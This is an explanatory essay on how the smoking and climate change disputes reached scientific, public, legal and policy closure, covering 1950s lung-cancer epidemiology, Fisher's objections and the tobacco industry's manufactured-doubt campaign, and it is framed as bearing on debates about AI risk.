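# How the industry-prolonged disputes over smoking and climate change closed, and what that implies for AI risk

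## What it means for a scientific dispute to close

A scientific dispute is a disagreement among researchers over a question that evidence could answer, such as whether smoking causes lung cancer or whether burning coal and oil warms the planet. Most such disputes end without anyone outside the field noticing. But when a profitable product is at stake, newspapers, courts and legislatures may treat the question as open for decades after researchers have answered it and moved on. Smoking and climate change are the best-known cases, and in both, the companies that sold the product worked to keep the question open. People now compare them with the dispute over AI risk, meaning the possibility of severe harm from advanced AI through misuse or loss of human control. How useful the comparison is depends on how, and to what extent, the two older disputes have ended.

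Scientists and the public can differ widely on whether a claim is true. *Expert credibility in climate change* (Anderegg, Prall and colleagues, 2010) examined the publications of 1,372 climate researchers and found that 97–98% of the most active ones accepted the main claims of human-caused climate change. The American public at the time had substantial doubts about both the cause and whether scientists agreed on it. Such a gap can also arise without an industry prolonging the dispute. Medical researchers have long rejected the claim that vaccines cause autism, and in 2010 a journal retracted the best-known paper behind it. Even so, Chan (2017) reports in *Countering False Beliefs* that 6% of Americans told Gallup that vaccines cause autism, and over half were unsure. Chan concludes that agreement among scientists is not enough to produce agreement among the public.

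### Four kinds of closure

Since a dispute can be over in one place and alive in another, it helps to have separate names for the places.

Scientific closure is the point at which researchers in the field stop treating a question as open. For example, the chemist Linus Pauling once proposed that DNA was a triple helix, but geneticists now start from the double helix. The French sociologist Bruno Latour called such a result a "black box", the engineers' term for a device that people use without looking inside. Boston University School of Public Health's *How Do We Know When We Know Something?* (2017) adds that anyone may still open the box, but doing so means retracing old steps. Scientific closure therefore describes how researchers behave, and new evidence could in principle undo it.

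Public closure happens when a large majority of the public accepts the answer and that majority remains stable as the news changes. For example, most Americans now accept that smoking causes lung cancer.

Legal closure is a judgment or settlement that assigns responsibility and ends or sharply limits the companies' ability to contest it. In 2006 a US federal judge ruled that the major cigarette companies had defrauded the public about the harms of smoking and ordered them to publish corrections.

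Policy closure means that binding rules rest on the scientific finding and survive changes of government. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has outlasted nearly every government that signed it. US climate rules have been less durable. They rested on the Environmental Protection Agency's 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, and the agency has since repealed that finding.

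Scientific agreement, government action, legal settlements and company admissions do not come in a fixed order. A government may act on a danger before researchers agree about it, and a company may pay to settle a lawsuit without conceding the science.

### How disputes end, and who can prevent it

The four kinds of closure describe where a dispute has ended. An older body of work, collected by the philosopher H. Tristram Engelhardt and the bioethicist Arthur Caplan in *Scientific Controversies* (1987), is about how disputes end. In his chapter of that book the philosopher Tom Beauchamp distinguished five ways:

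- sound argument: one position proves correct on the evidence, and the reasoning for it defeats the rival positions
- consensus: the participants come to share one view, whether or not it is correct
- procedure: a body with authority, such as a court or an expert panel, decides the matter under agreed rules
- negotiation: the parties bargain their way to a compromise that each can accept
- loss of interest, which Beauchamp called natural death: people stop caring and the argument fades

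The philosopher of science Ernan McMullin uses broader categories in his own chapter. He says a controversy reaches "resolution" when the participants agree on the merits of the evidence, "closure" when something other than the evidence ends it (such as the authority of a state or church), and "abandonment" when the participants give up on it. His "closure" is narrower than the ordinary sense, which covers all three endings and is the one needed for smoking and climate. But his distinction still matters, because a court can end a dispute over cigarettes without adding to what doctors know about them.

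An interested party, such as a company whose product is under suspicion, has much more power over some of these endings than others. Negotiation is the easiest for it to block, because a settlement requires its agreement. Loss of interest is nearly as easy to prevent, because anyone with a budget can keep the argument going by commissioning another study or advertisement, though the company may welcome fading attention if it comes before a regulator acts. The company may have little influence over consensus among specialists, who can check one another's data, but a good deal more over consensus among the public, who have to take somebody's word.

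Sound argument is a harder case. A company cannot change what smoke does to a lung, but it can withhold its own studies and pay for others that make the evidence less clear, so the argument takes longer to win. In *Cooperation, Creativity and Closure*, a mathematical treatment of how researchers come to agree, closure depends on norms of disclosure and cooperation. If that is right, a party that keeps its results secret can slow closure without publishing any false claims.

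The remaining way to close a dispute is by procedure, through the decision of a court or an agency. A company can argue its case, appeal the decision and lobby to have the rules rewritten, but it cannot prevent a decision by refusing to agree, because a judge may rule against a defendant who concedes nothing. This seems to be the main reason courts matter so much in the history of both disputes. The weakness of procedure is that another court or administration may reverse the result.

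### Measuring scientific closure

Both sides in a public dispute tend to claim that science is with them, so it would be useful to be able to date scientific closure without relying on anyone's say-so. The sociologists Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman proposed a way to do this in *The Temporal Structure of Scientific Consensus Formation* (2010). They wanted to find out whether a field was still arguing by looking only at which papers cite which, without asking experts or reading the papers. The sociologists adams and Light set out the steps most fully in *Scientific consensus, the law, and same sex parenting outcomes* (2015), which applies the method to a different subject.

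Shwed and Bearman first collect the literature on a question with a keyword search. For ultraviolet light and skin cancer, they combined words like "solar" and "tanning" with words like "cancer" and "melanoma". They then build a network in which each paper is a point and each citation is a link between two points. The network covers a limited span of years, and moving that span forward through time produces a series of snapshots.

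In each snapshot an algorithm looks for camps, that is, groups of papers that mostly cite one another and seldom cite outsiders. A number called modularity, written Q, expresses how sharply the network splits. Ignoring the direction of citations, the standard formula is

Q = Σ [ L/m − (d/2m)² ]

where the sum runs over the camps, m is the number of links in the whole network, L is the number of links inside a given camp, and d is the number of link-ends attached to that camp's papers. The first term is the share of links that fall inside the camp. The second is the share one would expect there if the links fell at random. Suppose a literature consists of two equally large camps that never cite each other. Each holds half the links, where chance alone would give it a quarter, so Q = 2 × (0.5 − 0.25) = 0.5. If instead 45 citations in every 100 cross the line between the camps, Q drops to 0.05,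 and the division has almost gone.

Modularity also depends on the size of the network, so the analyst scales it by the logarithm of the number of papers before comparing years. A high scaled value suggests rival camps, and a falling one suggests that the camps are merging. Shwed and Bearman count a value that falls and stays low as consensus.

The curves for climate and smoking looked quite different. In Shwed and Bearman (2012), *Symmetry Is Beautiful*, a reply to critics, the two authors describe climate research as a "spiral": scientists answer a question quickly, and the answer raises new questions in new areas. According to The Conversation's *Exxon climate revelations are just part of a long history*, the method puts the settling of the main question, whether humans are causing the warming, in the early 1990s. Researchers then went on to narrower problems such as the behaviour of clouds.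 Smoking research in the 1950s was "cyclical", meaning that it kept returning to the same questions without settling them, and the argument in the journals rose and fell for decades. (Research on vaccines and autism gave a third shape, "flat", in which scientists have no real disagreement among themselves but keep answering critics from outside.)

Official reports came out at different points on these curves. The US Surgeon General's first report on smoking was published in 1964, before the smoking curve had settled. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research, published its 1995 report just after the steep part of the decline and its 2007 report well after the field had agreed.

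The Conversation attributes the slower consensus on smoking to cigarette companies paying for research that was biased but publishable, which was feasible because it is easy to design a smoking study that finds no significant effect. Climate science offered less room for this because temperature records were public and the physics was well established, so fossil fuel companies put more of their effort into think tanks and public relations. The explanation is plausible, but it makes the smoking curve a less reliable guide to timing. If company money helped keep the journals divided, it partly accounts for the late consensus, and the evidence may have been good enough some time earlier.

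A more general limit is that a split in citations need not reflect a disagreement. Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark objected in *Detecting Communities through Network Data* (2012) that the method treats every citation as friendly and every missing citation as a sign of dispute, whereas scientists sometimes cite a paper to attack it. *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists* likewise describes negative citations as relatively frequent. Shwed and Bearman answered that the critics had misunderstood the role of the camps in the procedure, and that sorting citations into friendly and hostile would bring back the expert judgment the method was meant to avoid.

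The reply does not deal with specialisation, though. In HIV/AIDS research, where citation camps tend to follow disciplines, *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields* found that modularity generally rose between 1988 and 2008, which may mean only that researchers were working on more separate problems. A low score shows that a field has converged, but not on what. To find that out, adams and Light had to read the most-cited tenth of the papers from several periods. The method is therefore a useful independent check on the date of closure, but it does not replace reading the science.

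### Manufactured doubt and honest dissent

Manufactured doubt is an organised effort by an interested party to make a finding look less certain than the evidence warrants. This excludes a stubborn scientist working alone, because the effort is not organised, and a company that points out a real gap in the evidence, because the doubt is warranted.

The environmental health researchers Rebecca Goldberg and Laura Vandenberg compared five examples in *Distract, delay, disrupt* (2019): the tobacco industry; coal companies and black lung disease; the sugar industry and heart disease; the chemical company Syngenta and its weedkiller atrazine; and the Marshall Institute, an American think tank that disputed climate science. They went on to sort what these organisations had done into 28 tactics. Five turned up in every case:

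- attacking the design of unwelcome studies
- recruiting reputable people to defend the preferred view
- misrepresenting data
- using exaggerated or absolute language
- influencing government agencies or laws

Other tactics, such as suppressing incriminating information and blaming other causes, appeared in most cases but not all. The sugar industry blamed dietary fat for rising rates of chronic disease. Syngenta personally attacked a critic of atrazine. The Marshall Institute gave federal officials a report that attributed global warming to the sun and included only the charts that supported this claim. The White House received the report well.

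The list is more useful for describing such campaigns than for spotting new ones. Goldberg and Vandenberg started from five cases that were already notorious and did not check the list against honest disputes, so it is hard to know how many of the tactics would appear there too. Some surely would, since peer reviewers are supposed to challenge a study's design, and people with good evidence also exaggerate. Goldberg and Vandenberg accept that some tactics have legitimate uses, and they give more weight to hiding results than to, say, hosting a conference.

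The people who spread manufactured doubt may also be sincere. A journalist, an official or a scientist can pass on a misleading claim in good faith, and the tobacco campaign seems to have relied to some extent on scientists doing so. *Inventing Conflicts of Interest* (Brandt, 2012) describes an industry programme, beginning in the 1950s, that worked to create a scientific controversy by building financial ties with academics. Even if an academic paid by the programme believed everything he published, the programme would still count as manufactured doubt.

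The two usually differ, then, in the gap between what an organisation knows and what it tells the public, rather than in their conclusions or tone. Outsiders can rarely see that gap without internal documents, meaning company memos, studies and letters not meant for publication, which companies do not normally hand over. Some have been leaked. Many of the rest have come from discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. Goldberg and Vandenberg regarded discovery as essential to all five of their cases.

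Preemption is the rule that federal law can bar claims or rules under state law. A company sued in a state court for failing to warn its customers may use it as a defence, arguing that a federal labelling law already governs the warning. If the judge agrees early enough, the claim fails before the company has to hand over internal documents.

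## 1950–1964: How smoking was shown to cause lung cancer

Lung cancer was rare in 1900. In England and Wales, recorded deaths from it rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Some doctors thought better diagnosis accounted for most of the increase. But recorded deaths from respiratory cancer had climbed as fast in country districts as in the cities with the best hospitals, so better diagnosis was unlikely to explain the whole increase. Researchers began looking for a cause in the environment, and they mainly suspected polluted air and tobacco.

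The earliest studies to compare lung cancer patients' smoking habits with other people's came from Germany. In 1939 Müller found 3 non-smokers among 86 men with lung cancer and 14 among 86 healthy men of the same ages. Another German study followed in 1943. Scientists writing in English seldom cited either study until much later, partly because of the war, according to *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*.

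### Comparing patients with and without cancer

Much larger studies appeared in Britain and the United States in 1950. Both used the case-control design, in which researchers compare the pasts of people who already have a disease (the cases) with those of similar people who do not (the controls).

The British study was the work of the physician Richard Doll and the statistician Austin Bradford Hill. Doll and Hill (1950), in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, describe how twenty London hospitals notified them of new cancer patients. Interviewers asked each lung cancer patient for a detailed smoking history. They then put the same questions to a patient of the same sex and age group, usually in the same hospital, who did not have cancer. The men's answers were as follows:

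| | Smokers | Non-smokers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men with lung cancer | 647 | 2 | 649 |
| Men without cancer | 622 | 27 | 649 |

Nearly all the men had smoked (99.7% of those with lung cancer and 95.8% of the controls), so the difference is clearer in the odds, meaning the number of smokers for every non-smoker. The odds were 647/2, or 323.5, among the men with lung cancer and 622/27, or about 23, among the controls. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 14.

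A case-control study cannot measure risk directly, because the researchers choose how many people without the disease to include. But when a disease is rare, the odds ratio is close to the relative risk, which is the risk among smokers divided by the risk among non-smokers. This holds only if the controls smoke about as much as the population the patients came from. If the London controls did, smokers there had roughly 14 times the risk of non-smokers.

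The figure of 14 is imprecise because non-smokers were so scarce. Kinlen (2005) recalls in *Sir Richard Doll, epidemiologist* that about 80% of British men smoked in 1950, and Doll and Hill also counted anyone who had ever smoked a cigarette a day for a year as a smoker. Two more non-smokers among the lung cancer patients would have cut the ratio to 7. It was much more certain that there was some association, because Doll and Hill calculated that chance alone would produce such a difference less than once in a million tries. Among the men who smoked, those with lung cancer were also more likely to smoke heavily, with 26% smoking 25 or more cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5% of the controls.

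In the American study, Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham found that 1.3% of 605 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with an estimated 14.6% of other hospital patients of the same ages. These percentages give an odds ratio of about 13. *Can yesterday's smoking research inform today's shiftwork research* quotes Wynder's later recollection that he and Graham included no statistical testing in their paper because the risks were so large.

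Both studies relied on patients' own accounts of their smoking, and a patient with a chest disease might exaggerate how much he had smoked. An interviewer who knew the diagnosis might also question a lung cancer patient more closely about smoking. Doll and Hill could check for both biases. Patients with other respiratory diseases, who had as much reason to blame tobacco, did not report unusual amounts of smoking. The interviewers had also questioned 209 people whom they wrongly believed to have lung cancer, and the smoking habits they recorded for these people matched those of the other patients without lung cancer.

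If smoke causes lung cancer, smokers who inhale should get it more often than those who don't, but Doll and Hill found no sign of this. Among the smokers they interviewed, 61.6% of those with lung cancer said they inhaled, against 67.2% of those in the control group. The difference disappeared when Doll and Hill compared the cancer patients with everyone else they had interviewed and allowed for age and sex. They accepted the finding as an anomaly and concluded that smoking was an important factor in lung cancer, saying they could not imagine a common cause of both smoking and the disease.

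### Following smokers over time

Other researchers worried about the control groups. Korteweg (1956), in *The Significance of Selection in Prospective Investigations*, agreed that the evidence against smoking was very strong, but thought the choice of comparison group left all such studies open to a serious objection. A prospective study avoids both this problem and the problem of memory. Researchers ask a large group of people whether they smoke, wait, and count who dies of what. Because people answer years before any diagnosis, the diagnosis can't affect their answers. The drawback is that the study must be large and long, because, as the statistician Jerome Cornfield explained, few people in any group will develop a particular disease in a given year.

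Two such studies reported early results in 1954. For *The mortality of doctors in relation to their smoking habits* (1954), Doll and Hill had asked about 60,000 British doctors how much they smoked, and about 40,000 had replied. Deaths from lung cancer again rose with the amount smoked. In the United States, Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn of the American Cancer Society followed 187,783 men. The epidemiologist Abraham Lilienfeld, in *The Case Against the Cigarette*, gives their final results, after 44 months, as 12.8 lung cancer deaths a year per 100,000 non-smokers and 127.2 per 100,000 cigarette smokers, a ratio of almost 10. Men who had quit had a lower rate than those who still smoked, and the longer ago they had quit, the lower it was. A third study, of about 249,000 holders of US government life insurance, also found a ratio of about 10.

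Joseph Berkson, a statistician at the Mayo Foundation, suspected that the prospective studies had their own bias, because the people who entered them were not typical and the non-smokers among them might have been unusually healthy to begin with. In *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*, Zwahlen (2009) describes how Cornfield and five colleagues answered him in 1959. An advantage that came only from how people entered the study would wear off over time, so the death rates of smokers and non-smokers should have drawn closer together. Instead, the association between smoking and lung cancer was stronger later in the study.

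Laboratory evidence was more mixed. In 1953 Wynder, Graham and Adele Croninger produced skin cancers in mice by painting them with cigarette tar, but attempts to produce lung tumours in animals mostly failed. Human tissue was more informative. Pathologists who examined the airways of dead men found more abnormal cells in those who had smoked more, and took these cells to be precursors of cancer.

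### Fisher's objection

The best-known critic was R. A. Fisher, who had developed much of modern statistics, including the principle that an experimenter should assign treatments at random. In *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics* (1958), he argued that if two things occur together, the first may cause the second, the second may cause the first, or something else may cause both. Random assignment eliminates the last two possibilities, because chance alone decides who gets the treatment. But no one could order a thousand teenagers to smoke thirty cigarettes a day and forbid another thousand to smoke, so Fisher held that all three possibilities remained for smoking and lung cancer.

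Fisher thought it most likely that a person's genes caused both smoking and lung cancer. Inbred strains of mice differ in how often they get cancer, at what age and of what type, so people with different genes probably do too. People also choose whether to smoke, and some who prefer a pipe never take to cigarettes. Fisher argued that it would not be surprising if cigarette smokers, pipe smokers and non-smokers differed genetically, and that if they did, their cancers should be expected to differ too.

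Most of the evidence from the 1950s was consistent with this hypothesis. Fisher had read that nineteen investigations agreed with Hill's, and he dismissed them as "mere repetitions of evidence of the same kind". Prospective studies could not rule the hypothesis out either, because people have their genes before they smoke their first cigarette. Genes could also explain the link with the amount smoked, if those that raise the risk of cancer most also produce the strongest craving. The same craving would make it harder to stop, so former smokers would tend to have genes that carry a lower risk of cancer.

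Fisher also pointed to the result on inhaling, which he thought Doll and Hill had brushed aside, and regretted that they had left inhaling out of their survey of doctors. The complaint about the survey seems fair. But he also wrote that they had blamed the patients for misunderstanding the question about inhaling, when they had said that the interviewers did not think the patients had misunderstood it. His other argument was that women had taken up smoking in large numbers while lung cancer was increasing faster in men. This overlooks how slowly the disease develops. Doll and Hill had already noted that most women old enough to get lung cancer had never smoked or had only recently started.

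Fisher smoked and consulted for tobacco firms. The New Atlantis' *Correlation, Causation, and Confusion* mentions this as a possible conflict of interest but adds that his general concern was valid. His genetic hypothesis could be tested regardless of who paid him, and he called for that research himself. *Epidemiologic Causation* (2009) names Berkson and Jerzy Neyman as other distinguished statisticians who criticised the causal claim.

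### Cornfield's inequality

Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues replied in a long review, *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959). They did not rule out such a gene, but asked how common it would have to be if it, rather than smoking, accounted for the whole difference in risk.

Suppose that smoking is harmless and that a hidden factor, such as a gene, multiplies the risk of lung cancer by r. Let p₁ be the share of smokers who have the factor and p₀ the share of non-smokers who have it. Smokers will then appear to have a higher risk, by a ratio of

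[1 + p₁(r − 1)] / [1 + p₀(r − 1)]

If the factor is more common among smokers, this ratio increases with r but never exceeds p₁/p₀, which it reaches only if nobody without the factor gets lung cancer. So if smokers have nine times the risk of non-smokers, the factor must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers.

This requirement is hard to meet. If 10% of non-smokers have the gene, at least 90% of smokers must have it. If 12% of non-smokers have it, 108% of smokers would need to have it, which is impossible. The gene must also be extremely dangerous. If 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers had a gene that multiplied the risk of lung cancer by ten, smokers would have only 4.8 times the risk of non-smokers. Cornfield and colleagues put heavy smokers' risk at about 60 times that of non-smokers, so the gene would need to be at least 60 times as common among heavy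 smokers as among non-smokers.

The inequality does not rule out a hidden factor that explains part of the difference. The argument also relies on a judgement that no sufficiently strong factor exists, and *Semiparametric sensitivity analysis* (2021) quotes the review's statement that "no such agent has been found or suggested". A large difference is not always enough to support such a judgement. *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (Zhang and Small, 2026) gives the example of Linus Pauling, who reported with a colleague in 1976 that cancer patients taking vitamin C lived about 210 days, against about 50 for similar patients who did not. The comparison did not account for how advanced each patient's cancer was, and randomised trials later found no benefit.

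It therefore mattered which differences between smokers and non-smokers researchers had already allowed for. In a study he began in 1959, Hammond paired each of 36,975 men who smoked at least 20 cigarettes a day with a man who had never smoked regularly and who was similar in age, race, religion, education, drinking, exercise, medical history and much else. *Stochastic Sensitivity Analysis for Matched Observational Studies* (2026) reports that exactly one man died of lung cancer in 122 of the pairs, the smoker in 110 and the non-smoker in 12. Even after matching, then, the smokers' deaths in these pairs outnumbered the non-smokers' by 9.17 to 1.

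Later research found that Fisher was right that such genes exist. Zhang and Small cite a 2012 study showing that variants on chromosome 15 affect both smoking and, separately, lung cancer. But among people who smoked the same amount, those with two copies of the risky variant had only about 1.7 times the odds of lung cancer of those with none. Even if every smoker had two copies and every non-smoker had none, the variant would produce a ratio of only about 1.7 between smokers and non-smokers, while the studies had found a ratio of nine or ten.

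According to *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, scientists rejected Fisher's genetic hypothesis in the 1950s mainly because of the trend in deaths. Lung cancer had multiplied within a few decades, and a population's genes do not change that fast. Fisher offered better diagnosis and the growth of cities as other explanations for the rise, but neither involves genes. Researchers did not carry out the most direct test until 1996, when they compared identical twins of whom only one smoked and found more lung cancer in the smokers.

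### The Surgeon General's report of 1964

Official bodies had begun to accept the causal claim before the public argument with Fisher was over. A study group that included members of the American Cancer Society and the National Cancer Institute endorsed it in 1957, and Britain's Royal College of Physicians did so in 1962. The US Surgeon General, the government's chief spokesman on public health, had issued statements on smoking in 1957 and 1959. In June 1961 four American health organisations asked President Kennedy for a commission on what the government should do about smoking. The administration hesitated, and the Surgeon General, Luther Terry, decided to have a new committee review all the evidence first. He explained in the foreword to the committee's report, the Public Health Service's *Smoking and Health*, that much new data had appeared since 1959.

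Terry chose the committee in a way that made its verdict difficult for the industry to disown. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* (Parascandola, Weed and Dasgupta, 2006) describes a list of about 150 physicians and scientists who had taken no public position on the question. Medical associations, health charities, federal agencies and the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association, could each strike off any name for any reason. The ten people chosen did not include Hammond, Wynder or anyone else who had led the research. They included only one epidemiologist and only one statistician.

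The committee set out five criteria for deciding whether an association was causal. Parascandola and colleagues trace how it applied them to lung cancer:

- consistency, or whether different studies agree: all seven prospective studies found an association, as did nearly all the case-control studies
- strength: across the prospective studies, smokers died of lung cancer at 10.8 times the rate of non-smokers
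- specificity, or whether the cause is tied to a particular disease: smoking was linked to many diseases, but far more strongly to lung cancer than to others
- temporal relationship, or whether the cause comes first: people began smoking long before they fell ill
- coherence, or whether the evidence makes sense together: the risk rose with the amount smoked, deaths had increased after cigarettes became popular, and smokers' airways contained abnormal cells

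The committee gave little weight to two American Tobacco Company studies that had found no extra deaths among the company's workers, many of them heavy smokers, because the studies compared them with the general public, which includes people too sick to hold a job. The committee acknowledged that researchers had failed to produce lung tumours in animals but did not treat this as decisive. It concluded that cigarette smoking causes lung cancer in men, and that the evidence for women, though more limited, pointed the same way.

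The 1964 report's conclusions about other cancers were more cautious. The table compares them with those of a later Surgeon General's report, using ratios from the prospective studies available in 1964.

| Cancer | Smokers' death rate relative to non-smokers | Verdict in 1964 | Verdict in 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 10.8 | Cause | Cause |
| Larynx | 5.4 | Cause, in men | Cause |
| Oesophagus | 3.4 | Not established | Cause |
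| Bladder | 1.9 | Not established | Not established |

Parascandola and colleagues found that the committee applied its criteria unevenly, discussing specificity and timing only for lung cancer. Strength and coherence seem to have counted most. The standard was demanding, and scientists have since established that smoking causes all four cancers.

### What scientists still disagreed about

After 1964, many researchers moved on to questions that took the link with lung cancer for granted. In *Lung cancer*, for example, Hems (1969) took cigarettes to be the most important cause and asked why some countries had more lung cancer per cigarette than others. Scientists still had to work out which substances in smoke did the damage and how much smoking contributed to other diseases. By that standard, the question of whether smoking caused lung cancer was closed for much of the field during the 1960s,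 though the citation measure suggests that the wider literature on smoking took longer to settle.

A few critics never accepted that smoking causes lung cancer. Berkson continued to disagree after the report, according to an archivist's note to the 1959 Newsweek article *Diagnosis*. In 1975 the American Journal of Public Health published Sterling's *A critical reassessment of the evidence bearing on smoking*. In 1977 the British researcher P. R. J. Burch was still disputing what the evidence on inhaling could show, in *The Biology of Cancer*.

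Burch also argued that the change in men's smoking since 1900 should have raised their lung cancer rate only about 2.9-fold, whereas the recorded rate had risen a hundredfold. Peto (1977), in *J. Peto replies*, objected that this treated the pipe tobacco, cigars and snuff of the 1880s as being as harmful, ounce for ounce, as modern pipe tobacco. He thought a factor of 5 to 10 more realistic, depending on age. To estimate the effect of better diagnosis, he used women's records up to 1951, because few women over 50 had by then smoked long enough to affect their risk. Women's recorded rates had risen by a factor of 5 at age 50 and about 15 in old age. Multiplying the two effects gave an expected increase for men of 25 to 150 times, a range that includes the recorded hundredfold rise.

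## 1953–1993: How the cigarette companies kept the question open

By the end of 1953, newspapers and magazines were reporting that cigarette tar had caused cancer in mice, and the cigarette companies feared for their sales. Paul Hahn, the president of American Tobacco, called his competitors to a meeting at the Plaza Hotel in New York on 14 December. According to Pacific Standard's *The Doubt Makers*, the companies had not held a meeting like this for more than a decade because they feared price-fixing charges. The heads of almost all the major manufacturers came, though Trinity College's *Conspiring to Fight Science* notes that Liggett's did not.

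The next day they met John Hill, who ran the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton and had quit smoking in the 1940s for his health. Brandt, in *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century*, calls the firm the most influential of its kind in the United States, with clients in steel, oil and aircraft.

Hill and Knowlton advised the companies to call for more research instead of denying the findings, as Tobacco Tactics' *Influencing Science Case Studies* describes. This was safer because the next study might contradict a denial, but a call for more research would sound reasonable whatever it found. Hill also proposed that the industry fund its own research. PR Watch's *How Hill & Knowlton Pioneered Unsound Science* quotes Brandt's view that this implied the existing studies were inadequate and made the companies look like committed participants in the science.

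### The Frank Statement

On 4 January 1954 the companies published a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in 448 newspapers in 258 cities. It reached an estimated 43 million people, more than a quarter of the US population. Associations of tobacco growers and warehouse owners signed it alongside the manufacturers.

The text survives in an archive copy headed *Jan. 4, 1954*. The companies began with the experiments on mice, which they said cancer researchers did not regard as conclusive. They dealt with the much stronger evidence from human patients in a few lines, as "statistics purporting to link cigarette smoking with the disease", and added that such statistics could equally incriminate many other aspects of modern life. They said they believed their products were not injurious to health, and then made several promises:

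- to treat people's health as a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business"
- to cooperate closely with public health authorities
- to help pay for research "into all phases of tobacco use and health"
- to put a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity and national repute" in charge of it, with advice from scientists who had no stake in the cigarette industry

Some of the scientific claims were defensible in January 1954, when authorities still disagreed and the first two large prospective studies had not yet been published. The promises are a better test of the companies' good faith, because keeping them was entirely up to the companies. The press mostly responded with approval.

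### The Tobacco Industry Research Committee

The companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee to carry out the promised research, and renamed it the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964. Its first full-time chairman, Timothy Hartnett, had just retired as president of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. Its executive secretary, W. T. Hoyt, came from Hill and Knowlton and had no scientific training.

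The scientific director was Clarence Cook Little, a geneticist who had once run the forerunner of the American Cancer Society. He had spent much of his career breeding mice that differed in their susceptibility to cancer, and he thought heredity mattered far more than smoke. His deputy, Robert Hockett, had held the equivalent post at the sugar industry's research foundation, as *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* records. The companies chose the members of the scientific advisory board, and none of the original members was known to favour the view that cigarettes caused disease.

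By the early 1990s the organisation had given out more than $200 million in grants. Much of the money went to basic research on how cancer and heart disease develop, and a relatively small share to research on the effects of cigarettes. In a 1960 lawsuit, Little testified that the committee had done no studies of tobacco smoke because nobody had proved that smoke was carcinogenic. He had also refused to sponsor animal experiments, which he thought relevant only to animals, and the committee had paid for no epidemiology. Those were the two main methods other scientists were using to investigate the question.

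Yet in 1955 the journalist Edward R. Murrow had asked Little on television what would happen if research found a cancer-causing agent in cigarettes. Little promised that the committee would make it public immediately and that there would be efforts to remove it.

### Lawyers and special projects

The council's advisory board reviewed ordinary grant applications, but not the "special projects" that the council also funded. Bero, in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, reports that company lawyers took direct responsibility for many of the council's funding decisions from 1966, and that the council spent at least $14.6 million on special projects between 1972 and 1991. The lawyers also helped design the research and publicise the results. In its fraud case against the companies, the U.S. Department of Justice (2003) said that lawyers recommended projects, the companies approved them,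 and the council reported on them to a Committee of Counsel, made up of the companies' senior lawyers.

Law firms that represented the companies also paid for research directly. Bero's examples include work on genetic factors in lung disease and on the effects of stress and low-protein diets on health. A finding that stress contributes to heart disease may be sound, but it also lets a cigarette company argue in court that stress, rather than smoking, caused the disease.

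In 1978 Ernest Pepples, Brown & Williamson's general counsel, wrote to the company's chairman that the council had begun as a public relations effort and had since acquired legal and political uses. Research let the industry respond quickly to its critics, he wrote, and the industry had sponsored special projects "designed to find scientists and medical doctors who might serve as industry witnesses".

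Putting lawyers in charge also let the companies claim attorney-client privilege. Courts generally treat communications between a client and its lawyer as privileged, so the other side can't obtain them through discovery. Bero describes how Brown & Williamson's lawyers screened scientific reports from affiliated companies so that they could claim this protection. One of them, J. K. Wells, recommended in 1986 that the parent company, British American Tobacco, stop producing information abroad that might help people suing Brown & Williamson.

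The privilege protected the special-project papers for a long time. In 1992 H. Lee Sarokin, a federal judge in New Jersey, read some of them and ruled that the privilege did not cover documents that furthered a fraud. An appeals court set his order aside and removed him from the case because he no longer appeared impartial.

### What the companies' scientists wrote in private

Internal documents, most of which became public only after 1993, show that company scientists took the evidence seriously from the start. In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, reviewed 78 papers and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. In 1958 a British American Tobacco scientist reported on a visit to leading researchers in the United States and Canada, some of whom worked for the industry. All but one of the researchers visited believed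 smoking caused lung cancer.

Another Reynolds chemist, Alan Rodgman, wrote in 1962 that the evidence against cigarettes was overwhelming and the evidence on the other side scant. He also noted that the company had left much of its data on smoke unpublished because it concerned cancer-causing compounds or material that could be patented. A year later Reynolds told a schoolteacher in a letter that medical science had been unable to establish a direct causal link between smoking and any human disease.

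The executives who signed the Frank Statement may well have been sincere. Teague was a chemist, and his report doesn't prove what his company's president believed. Teague himself described the animal experiments as inconclusive, and a lawyer for the industry later recalled that many executives in 1953 expected the charges against cigarettes to prove false. It is much harder to believe they were still sincere in the 1960s, when their own scientists were telling them the charges were true.

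The companies persisted partly because of their earlier denials. PBS's *Act II, Scene 1* reproduces minutes of a 1962 British American Tobacco conference at which W. V. Reid, from an Australian affiliate, said the industry had had to start by "denying it at the P.R. level" and complained that this had left no room to manoeuvre. A company that found a way to make a safer cigarette could hardly advertise the improvement after years of saying that nothing was wrong with the old one.

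### "Doubt is our product"

The campaign's most quoted document is a 1969 memo, "Smoking and Health Proposal". SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* describes it as a plan to counter the industry's opponents by adding editorial text to cigarette advertisements. "Doubt is our product," its author wrote, "since it is the best means of competing with the 'body of fact'" in the public's mind. He also called doubt "the means of establishing a controversy".

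Some accounts attribute the memo to R. J. Reynolds, but Trinity College cites it to Brown & Williamson's records, and SourceWatch offers only an educated guess about who wrote it. The author may have believed the industry's side of the argument, since he also wrote that a controversy would give the company a chance to "put across the real facts about smoking and health". But he was clearly proposing to create a controversy among the public, whatever scientists thought.

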